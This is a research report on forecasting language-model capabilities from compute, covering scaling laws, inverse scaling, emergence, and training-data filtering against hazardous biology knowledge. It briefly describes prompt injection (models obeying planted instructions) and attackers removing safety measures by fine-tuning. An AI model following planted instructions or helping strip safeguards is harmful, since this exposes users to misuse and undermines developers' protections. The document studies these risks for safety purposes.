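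The split remained when the researchers measured the loss on the correct MMLU answers, which has no cutoff, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. Yet the overall training loss of the 80 models formed a single smooth cluster. Runs that looked alike on this average measure had therefore learned different things. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists such splits among the discontinuities that persist when the metric changes.

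The experiment is a limited guide to large models. Replacing part of a trained model is not the same as training it from the beginning, and much of the split concerned the answer format, not knowledge. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the first problem by using Pythia models trained in the ordinary way, with ten different seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smallest sizes, some models never learned it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models at each size did, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

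Within a single training run, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive saved snapshots. The jump coincided with a change in how the model's attention mechanism related tokens. When the researchers copied attention patterns from the snapshot just after the jump into the one just before it, they recovered most of the difference in performance. In artificial tasks, learning was more abrupt when the model had to find the relevant information in a longer input. Skills that depend on finding information in long inputs may therefore be especially sensitive to chance, though the largest Pythia model in the study was tiny by current standards.

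A developer that will train its large model only once can forecast such a skill only as a probability. Suppose 30% of training runs at the current size produce a model with the skill, and 80% of runs at the planned size would. With one run at each size, there is a 56% chance that the current model lacks the skill and the planned one has it, which would look like emergence. There is a 24% chance that both have it, a 14% chance that neither does, and a 6% chance that only the smaller model does.

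A task may be hard to predict if small runs with almost the same loss score very differently on it, especially if the scores form two groups. A score that rises and falls erratically from one model size to the next is another hint. Detecting either sign requires the developer to train several seeds, at least at small sizes. If even one of those runs learns the skill, the others' failure is weak evidence that a larger model will lack it.

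### Tasks on which larger models do worse

A forecaster can also get the direction of change wrong. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest, described in *Inverse Scaling*, to find tasks on which larger models perform worse. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11, after testing them on models trained with about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP.

One winner, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The correct answer is that he made a bad decision, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. Before this question, the prompt gives the model ten correctly answered examples. In all ten, the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could get them right by looking only at the outcome.

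Small models scored about 50%, which is chance. Scores began to fall below chance at around 10²² FLOP, apparently because the larger models had learned the misleading pattern and were applying it consistently. The trend reversed when Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested four sizes of PaLM, the largest of which used about five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. GPT-4 later did well on the task too.

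| PaLM parameters | Training compute, FLOP | Hindsight Neglect | Redefine | Repetitive Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7% | 71.5% | 22.0% |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0% | 64.7% | 39.9% |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8% | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3% | 44.1% | 90.6% |

A forecaster who had seen only the first two PaLM models would have expected Hindsight Neglect scores to keep falling, and one who had seen three might have concluded that scale made little difference overall. Neither forecaster would have had much reason to expect a score of 88%.

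The other two columns show that there was no general rule. In Redefine, the model must answer a question that depends on a new meaning given to a familiar symbol. PaLM kept getting worse at this with scale. In Repetitive Algebra, the model must solve a simple equation after seeing examples that mostly share the same answer. PaLM improved throughout, although GPT-3, Gopher and Anthropic's models had become worse with scale. Across all 11 tasks, PaLM's performance fell and then recovered on six, kept falling on four and rose on one.

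Wei and colleagues suggest that the U-shaped tasks contain an easier distractor task alongside the real one. In Hindsight Neglect, the distractor is judging whether the bet paid off. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and work out the value of the bet. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but another of their results fits it. When they added an example with written-out reasoning, the four PaLM models scored 54.9%, 56.5%, 90.8% and 97.1%, and the dip disappeared.

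Chance can produce a similar curve. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, networks learned to count between two numbers. Average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks became wider. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout, and the dip came entirely from a temporary fall in the proportion of runs that succeeded.

Performance can also rise and then fall, as McKenzie and colleagues found on a task that tests whether a model ignores instructions planted in its input. Attackers can exploit models that follow such instructions. None of the 11 tasks measures a dangerous capability, and the organizers withheld their larger prizes partly because the entries did not demonstrate serious real-world consequences. The results still matter for forecasting because they show that a trend across several models in a row can reverse.

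A score clearly below chance is the most useful warning of a reversal. A model guessing on two-option questions should be right about half the time, so one that is right only 20% of the time has learned something and is applying it to the wrong problem. The developer can then look for the distractor by comparing questions where the easy rule gives the right answer with questions where it doesn't. If the model succeeds where the rule works and fails where it doesn't, or if a small change to the prompt sharply improves the score, the low score is a poor guide to what a larger model will do.

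## How large the errors have been, and which methods do better

Researchers have forecast test scores to within a few percentage points when smaller models already showed the skill being tested, the training method stayed the same and the jump in compute was modest. Errors grow when any of these conditions fails. The first condition often fails for dangerous capabilities, because a developer wants a warning before any of its models has the skill.

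### Skills that smaller models already show

As well as GPT-4's loss, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a test that asks for short Python functions. It fitted a power law to models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

average of −log(pass rate) = a/C^k

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is training compute, and a and k are constants. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished, using only information it had before the run. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. GPT-4 closely matched the prediction for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the published chart. The other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The report gives no figures for the prediction errors.

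The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could use only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. A developer worried about a dangerous skill may have only problems of the excluded kind. On 45 hard exercises from the programming site LeetCode, for example, GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4 solved three. GPT-3.5's score of zero would have fit a successor that solved none or 20 equally well.

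Even for the included problems, the forecast does not determine the ordinary test score. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and solves the second a quarter of the time. Their average log pass rates are identical, because 0.5 × 0.5 equals 1 × 0.25, but their average pass rates are 50% and 62.5%.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, used a similar formula on twelve benchmarks and published the errors. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and fitted:

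−log(Q) = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy on the whole test, and A and α are constants for that test. On multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled the scores so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect result scored 1. They fitted the formula to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average error, percentage points | Error as a share of the score |
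|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| LBPP | Python programming | 1.5 | 13.4% |
| HumanEval | Python programming | 1.7 | 5.1% |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 2.6 | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 3.0 | 3.7% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 5.6 | 9.7% |
| Average of all twelve | | 2.0 | 4.7% |

The LBPP error is small in points only because the scores were low, at roughly 11%. Skills that are just emerging also have low scores, and for them the relative error can matter more. An attack that works 2% of the time instead of 1% is twice as useful to someone who can keep trying. The researchers also extended their formula to repeated attempts at coding problems, with an average error of 2.8 points on held-out results.

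The developer in the running example can apply the method directly, because its current and planned models both have 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which Krajewski and colleagues tested the formula. Suppose an earlier model with a tenth of the current one's compute solved 40% of a set of software-security problems, and the current model solves 55%. The negative logarithms are 0.916 and 0.598, so ten times the compute multiplied this quantity by 0.65. Another tenfold increase gives:

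0.598 × 0.65 = 0.39

e^−0.39 = 0.68

The forecast for the planned model is therefore 68%. If the current model's true score were 53%, the same calculation would give 64%, so a two-point error in one measurement moves the forecast by more than three points. Fitting the curve to several models would make the forecast less sensitive to an error in any one measurement.

An average error of 2.0 points would put the planned model between about 66% and 70%, and an error as large as the one on GSM8K would put it between 62% and 73%. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because they come from jumps of at most 6.7 times and the largest models tested used only about a thirtieth of the compute of the developer's current model. The ranges are also based on average errors, and the researchers did not calculate how often to expect larger ones.

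The fit excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, because their results were too noisy. All the models shared one design and training method, and none had gone through post-training. When the researchers trained a second set of models on web text alone, scores on coding and mathematics stayed near chance.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their direct formula with an indirect method that uses compute to predict a loss-like measure, then uses that measure to predict accuracy. The direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the indirect method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second. The extra stage does not always add this much error, since Meta's good forecast for ARC Challenge used an indirect method over a much larger jump. But a developer with usable scores from several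 of its own models has a good reason to extrapolate them directly.

### How many tasks follow a smooth trend

Twelve popular benchmarks may make task scores look more predictable than they are. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks for which Samir Gadre and colleagues had published results in 2024. They compared each task score with validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. Scores improved along a smooth curve that a simple formula could describe on only 18 tasks (39%). The other 28 fell into five types.

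| Type | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along a smooth, simple curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction at least once |
| Noisy | It improves, but individual models scatter widely |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | It changes little at first, then climbs steeply |

The choice of validation text could also reverse a comparison. Some of the models were trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more mixed collection that includes code. At a given loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models seemed to do better on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage. At a given loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed to do better, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same. Training on code probably lowers a model's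 loss on code more than it improves its reading, which would make the RedPajama models look worse at a given loss on code.

The details of a test also affected the trend. Lourie and colleagues found ten tasks that two research projects had both used, and at least three showed different trends in the two projects. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

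The BoolQ result also suggests that 39% may not be a fixed property of language models, since testing a wider range of models might move some tasks into the predictable group. The classification seems to rest on the shape of each curve, and it does not test whether a fit to small models would have predicted a larger model's performance. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the two projects may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better measurement and fitting could make forecasts more reliable.

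The disagreement with Krajewski and colleagues is smaller than it looks. They kept the training method constant, discarded results close to chance, and acknowledge that performance on some composite tasks may still improve in steps or change direction. A developer can also keep its training method constant, but it has less freedom in choosing tasks, because it can't replace a virology troubleshooting test that scales unevenly with one that scales smoothly.

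### Looking for a skill before it appears

Direct extrapolation fails when every existing model scores at chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got some information from such models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning made the skill appear in weaker models than it otherwise would have, and the more examples the researchers used, the weaker the model that could learn it.

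Their method has four steps:

1. Save snapshots of a small model during pretraining, so that there are versions with different losses.
2. Fine-tune each snapshot several times, using a different number of task examples each time.
3. For each number of examples, find the loss at which scores begin to rise above the starting level.
4. Extend the relationship down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should begin to show the skill without fine-tuning.

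For the third step, the researchers assumed that the score stays flat until the loss L drops below a turning point E, then rises in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the starting score and A is the slope. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

In this formula, k, α and C are fitted constants, and C does not stand for compute.

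Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to snapshots of an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted turning point was well within 0.1 nats of the real one. They then removed the better snapshots to see how early the method would have worked. On MMLU, it could predict the skill with 4.3 times less compute than the first model that showed it. The reduction was 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment, and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one prediction narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

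These leads are too short for the developer's tenfold jump. From 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a lead of 4.3 times reaches about 5.2 × 10²⁴, less than half the planned model's compute, and a lead of 1.9 times reaches only 2.3 × 10²⁴. The researchers' margin of 0.1 nats is also larger than the entire fall in loss predicted for the planned model, which is 0.065 or 0.046 nats depending on the version of the Chinchilla formula. A prediction could therefore meet their standard for success and still be wrong about whether the skill will appear in this model or a later one. Their own models were smaller, and at that scale a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by more.

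The most ambitious forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Meta's three LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved at most 0.16% of them on the first attempt. The method predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to begin solving them, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No such model existed, so Snell and colleagues could not check the forecast.

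To apply this method to a dangerous skill, the developer would need worked examples of the task, often several hundred even for the smallest useful fine-tuning set. It would also have to deliberately train models to do the thing it fears, and keep those models secure. The researchers add that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which combine many skills to carry out long tasks. Attacking a computer network is one such task.

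### Predicting one test from several others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided the cost of training new models by using existing ones. The researchers collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to look for a few weighted averages of the eight scores that captured most of the differences between models.

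The first component roughly measured general ability and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97%. To predict performance on a new task, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a model's three component values into a score.

In the main test, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. The targets included tasks that earlier work had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. The three components predicted these scores much better than training compute did, probably because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 new models, including Llama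 3.1 405B, which used about 450 times as much compute as the cutoff. The predictions held up well.

Ruan and colleagues used the same approach, with only weaker models, to accurately predict GPT-4's overall scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks in which a model acts over many rounds. Programming ability had a large weight in both predictions.

This method's long-range predictions depend on having the new model's benchmark scores. To predict how Llama 3.1 405B would do on an unfamiliar task, the researchers first needed its scores on familiar benchmarks, so the model had to exist already, as a later revision of their paper also clarifies. Before training a model, a developer would have to forecast the three components as well. It could do so from its own smaller models, because within a family the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.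 But the registered test started from measured scores, so it does not show how much error this extra forecast would add.

The method is more useful once training has begun. A developer could run cheap benchmarks on a partly trained model and use the results to decide when to begin an expensive security test. The developer would still need results on the security task from a range of other models, including some that had begun to succeed at it. It may not need to test every available model, since 12 well-chosen ones gave nearly the same results as 47 in predictions of the benefit of techniques such as written-out reasoning.

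### The range that a given amount of compute can reach

Another approach is to estimate how high a model could score after post-training, instead of predicting its exact score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues analyzed about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones on six benchmarks. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed, which they call the capability boundary. They found that this boundary rises with compute along an S-shaped curve.

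At 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the developer's current model used, the boundary was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The researchers set the boundary at the 98th percentile because the best result can be misleading. One modified model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. The researchers did not establish why, but overfitting to the benchmark or leaked test questions could explain the gap.

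Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary lasts by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute. On a measure that also counts how far scores lie from the boundary, using compute reduced the error by about a fifth. Using compute therefore improved the predictions, but by less than one might expect over such a crude baseline.

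Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old boundary. In a separate analysis by parameter count, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose between the earliest and latest dates in the data from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of this increase may come from training on more text rather than from post-training, but a forecast based on parameter count alone would have missed it.

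The study also contains good evidence for compute as a predictor. Although models fresh from pretraining often scored lower than models trained with less compute, the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. These best scores are arguably more relevant to misuse risk, because a capable attacker may improve a model after obtaining it.

The developer still can't use the boundary as a forecast for a much larger model. Each test covered only the range of compute that the earlier and later models shared, so the accuracy figures apply only to newer models within that range. The method also needs many evaluated models at each level of compute. Hundreds of openly available models have scores on general benchmarks, but a private test of biological or cyber skills may have results from only a few.

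### Does a general factor make dangerous skills predictable?

The component analyses support a serious objection to the claim that compute is a weak predictor. If one general factor explains most of the differences in benchmark scores, and compute raises that factor, then compute should predict dangerous skills too. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component was strongly related to compute within each model family. They also cite work by David Ilić in which a single factor explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards. Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in their data.

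The objection holds for large differences in compute, where a rough ranking of models is enough. The general factor is a much weaker predictor of how well the next model will perform a particular skill.

The first component can explain most of the variance across a set of tests but little or none of the variance in a particular test. Suppose eight tests have equal variance, and seven are perfectly correlated while the eighth is uncorrelated with them. The first component then explains seven-eighths of the total variance, or 87.5%, but none of the variance in the eighth test. The eight benchmarks that Ruan and colleagues used cover areas such as general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. None was designed to measure help with a biological weapon or an attack on a network, so the 80% figure can't show how closely those skills follow the general factor.

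Even a skill that follows it closely leaves room for large errors. Suppose the general factor explains 80% of the variance in a security test, and scores across models have a standard deviation of 20 points. The remaining 20% of the variance corresponds to a standard deviation of:

20 × √0.2 = 8.9 points

If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of models will score within 18 points of the prediction. That margin is larger than the 13-point gain forecast for the planned model in the earlier example, and it holds only if the developer already knows the new model's general ability exactly.

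A developer can make better predictions by using what it knows about its own models. If its current model scores eight points higher on the security test than its general ability would suggest, it is reasonable to expect that the successor may too, when both have the same data mix and post-training. But even related models can differ from skill to skill. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher on MMLU overall but did worse in college mathematics.

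The correlation may also depend on how developers have trained models so far. Larger models have usually been trained on more text of every kind and with newer methods, so many skills have improved together. A developer could break this pattern by changing the mix of training data, which could change one skill considerably while general benchmark scores barely change. Zhang and colleagues found that only the first of their three components clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the smaller components generally rose with compute too, but they compared models within families of base models, where training methods vary less. Compute may therefore be a poorer guide to a model's particular strengths when training methods change.

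The developer can check this on its past models by predicting each one's security score from general benchmarks and recording how far the actual score exceeded the prediction. If the difference has stayed at around eight points for several generations, adding eight points to the next forecast is sensible. If it has grown from two to eight to 15 points, the skill is improving faster than general ability, and the developer should extrapolate from past security scores instead.

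## What the training data contains matters more than how much there is

A forecast based on past models becomes less reliable when the developer changes the mix of training data. Several research groups have tested the effect of such changes by training matched models, some with text on a sensitive subject and some without.

### Removing hazardous biology from a language model

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a series of models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One learned from an unfiltered collection of web pages and scientific text. For the others, the researchers first removed documents on biology that might be relevant to weapons, then repeated a little of the remaining text to bring the total back to 550 billion. Every model therefore took about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP to train. (The formula 6ND gives 2.3 × 10²², mainly because it omits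 calculations that the training software repeated to save memory.)

To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology. About 8% of the web documents contained at least two of these terms, and the stronger version of the filter discarded all of those documents. The weaker version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which included more science, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even a version that used the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the training compute.

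The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about facts that relate to biological weapons but are not dangerous in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that presented each option separately and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

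| Test | No filter | Stronger filter | Weaker filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA, guessing the last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

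Filtering reduced the second hazardous-biology score to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, it removed 40% to 50% of the margin above chance. Most general scores barely changed, apart from an unexplained seven-point gain on LAMBADA with the weaker filter. A scaling law based on parameters and tokens would have predicted the same loss for all three models.

The experiment is a limited guide to misuse risk. Its questions test factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. The models were also weak by current standards, because the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio.

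Filtering also made the missing knowledge harder to restore. Developers often try to suppress dangerous knowledge after pretraining, but other researchers have consistently undone such safeguards with at most several hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat that number of tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. It is only about one 1,800th of the original training text, so a small quantity of the right text can affect a skill far out of proportion to its share of the tokens. O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting such text would be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than paying for the computing.

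The filter did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, blocked this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the relevant text in the prompt.

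Filtering seems less effective against general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Two other groups removed toxic material from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a few documents, but not for behavior that a model can learn from many kinds of text. If so, filtering should be better at removing specialist knowledge of virology than the ability to persuade.

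### How well the result has held up

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment that Anthropic ran on its own models. The paper does not give the models' size. The filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. Filtering reduced accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the margin above chance. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly.

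A model trained with another of Anthropic's filters did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. This filter used a smaller classifier followed by a large model given written instructions on what to flag. The large model had been the most accurate classifier in preliminary tests. The researchers suspect those tests were misleading because they used artificial documents, which differ from real web pages. A developer therefore cannot assume that a filter works because its classifier scores well in tests.

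The closest thing to a replication in 2026, Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. Removing tokens worked better, because a document about something else can still contain a useful medical passage. They give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

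Rathi and Radford found that their largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about a 30th. The developer in the running example is planning a tenfold increase in compute, and either kind of filtering could outweigh that increase within the filtered subject.

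Loss falls slowly as compute rises, so the factor of 7,000 makes the change in loss sound larger than it is. But filtering also had a large effect on other tests. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in subjects outside biology and medicine.

### Protein and genome models

Models trained on biological sequences provide a second test, because researchers can sort the training data by species. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids in the chain. This teaches them which sequences are common in nature, which helps them predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. ProteinGym, a widely used benchmark, measures the correlation between a model's ranking of mutations and the ranking from laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree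 perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Scaling up protein language models may help less than scaling up text models. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024) found diminishing returns with size and a plateau in training loss in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?* Their model with 35 million parameters predicted sequences about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) disagrees, citing studies in which loss followed a power law. It argues that existing models are undertrained, so further scaling should help substantially.

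Evidence that loss plateaus does not show that larger models get worse at predicting mutations. In experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, average ProteinGym correlations rose by about 0.2 between models with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained no larger models, so scores could still level off or fall beyond that size.

The same experiments show that the benefit of scale depends on the data. Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2, a standard protein model design, at five sizes on about 315 billion tokens each, using either all the available proteins or only the non-viral ones. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation for non-viral proteins rose by 0.232 with the full data and 0.231 with the filtered data. For viral proteins, it rose by 0.196 with the full data but only 0.071 with the filtered data, which is 36% as much (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). One family of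 viruses accounted for most of the difference, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and data.

The amount of data removed poorly predicted the effect. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the entries. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8%. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats and the widest by 0.161. The narrowest filter therefore had almost two-thirds of the effect of the widest, which removed 42 times as many entries.

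Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) found in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* that, even with the full data, larger models narrow the gap between viral proteins and well-modeled cellular ones by different amounts for different virus families. They also note that protein datasets are highly imbalanced.

Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, shows the effect of leaving data out at a much larger scale. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they trained one version with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens and another with 40 billion on 9.3 trillion. The larger version used roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, which is well above the 10²³ FLOP threshold that US policy has used for biological models. The researchers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes,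 which include animals, plants and fungi. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, they did this to reduce potential misuse.

Evo 2 predicted the genomes excluded from its training data poorly, and its predictions about proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with laboratory measurements. On bacterial and human proteins, however, it was competitive with the best protein models of a comparable type. Progress Educational Trust reports that when users asked it to generate the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA. Evo 2's 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion training tokens alone would have given no reason to expect this gap.

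Evo 2 is weaker evidence than the matched experiments because its developers did not train a second version that included the excluded genomes. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have done with them. They also cite work showing that further training on excluded data improved some of the missing abilities. In their own models, further training restored almost all of the lost performance and required few resources.

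### Can a large model infer or look up what was removed?

A large general model is trained on so much chemistry, biology and laboratory practice that it might infer what a filter removed. If so, data composition would matter less as models grow, and compute would become a better predictor again. O'Brien himself argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models become more capable. In its account of GRAM, an experimental method for controlling access to abilities with both beneficial and harmful uses, Anthropic raises a related concern that some of these abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

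In experiments so far, the difference between filtered and unfiltered models has widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found this, as did Maiwald and colleagues, who also cite a separate group that saw the same pattern in language models with up to 5 billion parameters. If larger models were better at inferring what was removed, the difference should have shrunk. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance suffered mainly on those families, which suggests that their models needed examples from each family and did not readily generalize from the others.

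In the protein experiments, the filtered models still improved somewhat in the removed subject, and the gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster. A large filtered model could therefore be more capable in that subject than a small unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues also found that further training on permitted, non-viral data recovered part of the lost skill, though an unfiltered model given the same training stayed ahead.

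None of these experiments tests the objection on the largest models, where it matters most. By the formula 6ND, the developer's planned model would use more than 500 times as much compute as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Those models also had no post-training in reasoning, which is probably how a larger model would reconstruct missing knowledge. The evidence gives little reason to expect small models to infer what their training data leaves out, but it doesn't show whether the largest models could.

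A more immediate problem is that a model can look up the knowledge missing from its training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use a relevant abstract when given one, and a model with a search tool can find its own. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person could use the same search tool without the model, which limits the uplift. This is convincing for a single fact on a public web page, but less so if the model can find and combine several technical papers that a novice would not understand. A knowledge test without search would miss that help, and only an uplift trial could measure it.

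### What a forecaster should ask about a dataset

A forecaster first needs to know how much of the text is relevant to the skill, including short passages in documents about other subjects. The developer's planned model will train on 6.32 trillion tokens. If one token in 10,000 came from relevant specialist text, that would be 632 million tokens, about twice as many as the further training in *Deep Ignorance* used. If the developer replaced those tokens with an equal number from cookery pages, the total would stay the same and the average loss would barely change, as in the earlier calculation for a rare skill.

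When and how often a model trains on a text also matters. O'Brien and colleagues used more scientific material in the last 50 billion tokens of training to raise their unfiltered model's score on hazardous biology. Two developers could have the same documents and produce different models if only one repeated the virology papers near the end of training.

If a developer says it filtered the data, the forecaster should ask what the developer removed and how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering "for harmful content", but the categories it lists are personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable material, and it leaves detection of individual harms to future work. OpenAI reports that it specifically filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for an open model, which is more relevant to misuse. But O'Brien and colleagues found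 that none of the leading developers that mentioned such filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the effect.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. *The time window before biological AI spreads* likewise says that the capabilities of biological models are hard for outsiders to judge when the datasets are proprietary or state-controlled.

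The developer can do better by training two small models, one on the planned data and one on the same data with the relevant text removed. Exam-style tests may be useless at this size, since Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for such tests to show whether filtering worked. The loss on a sample of specialist text can still reveal a difference. The developer can repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the gap is growing and express it as a multiple of compute. The comparison will miss anything the full-sized model can infer or look up, so the developer should also test the finished model with search tools and relevant documents.

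## Capabilities added after pretraining

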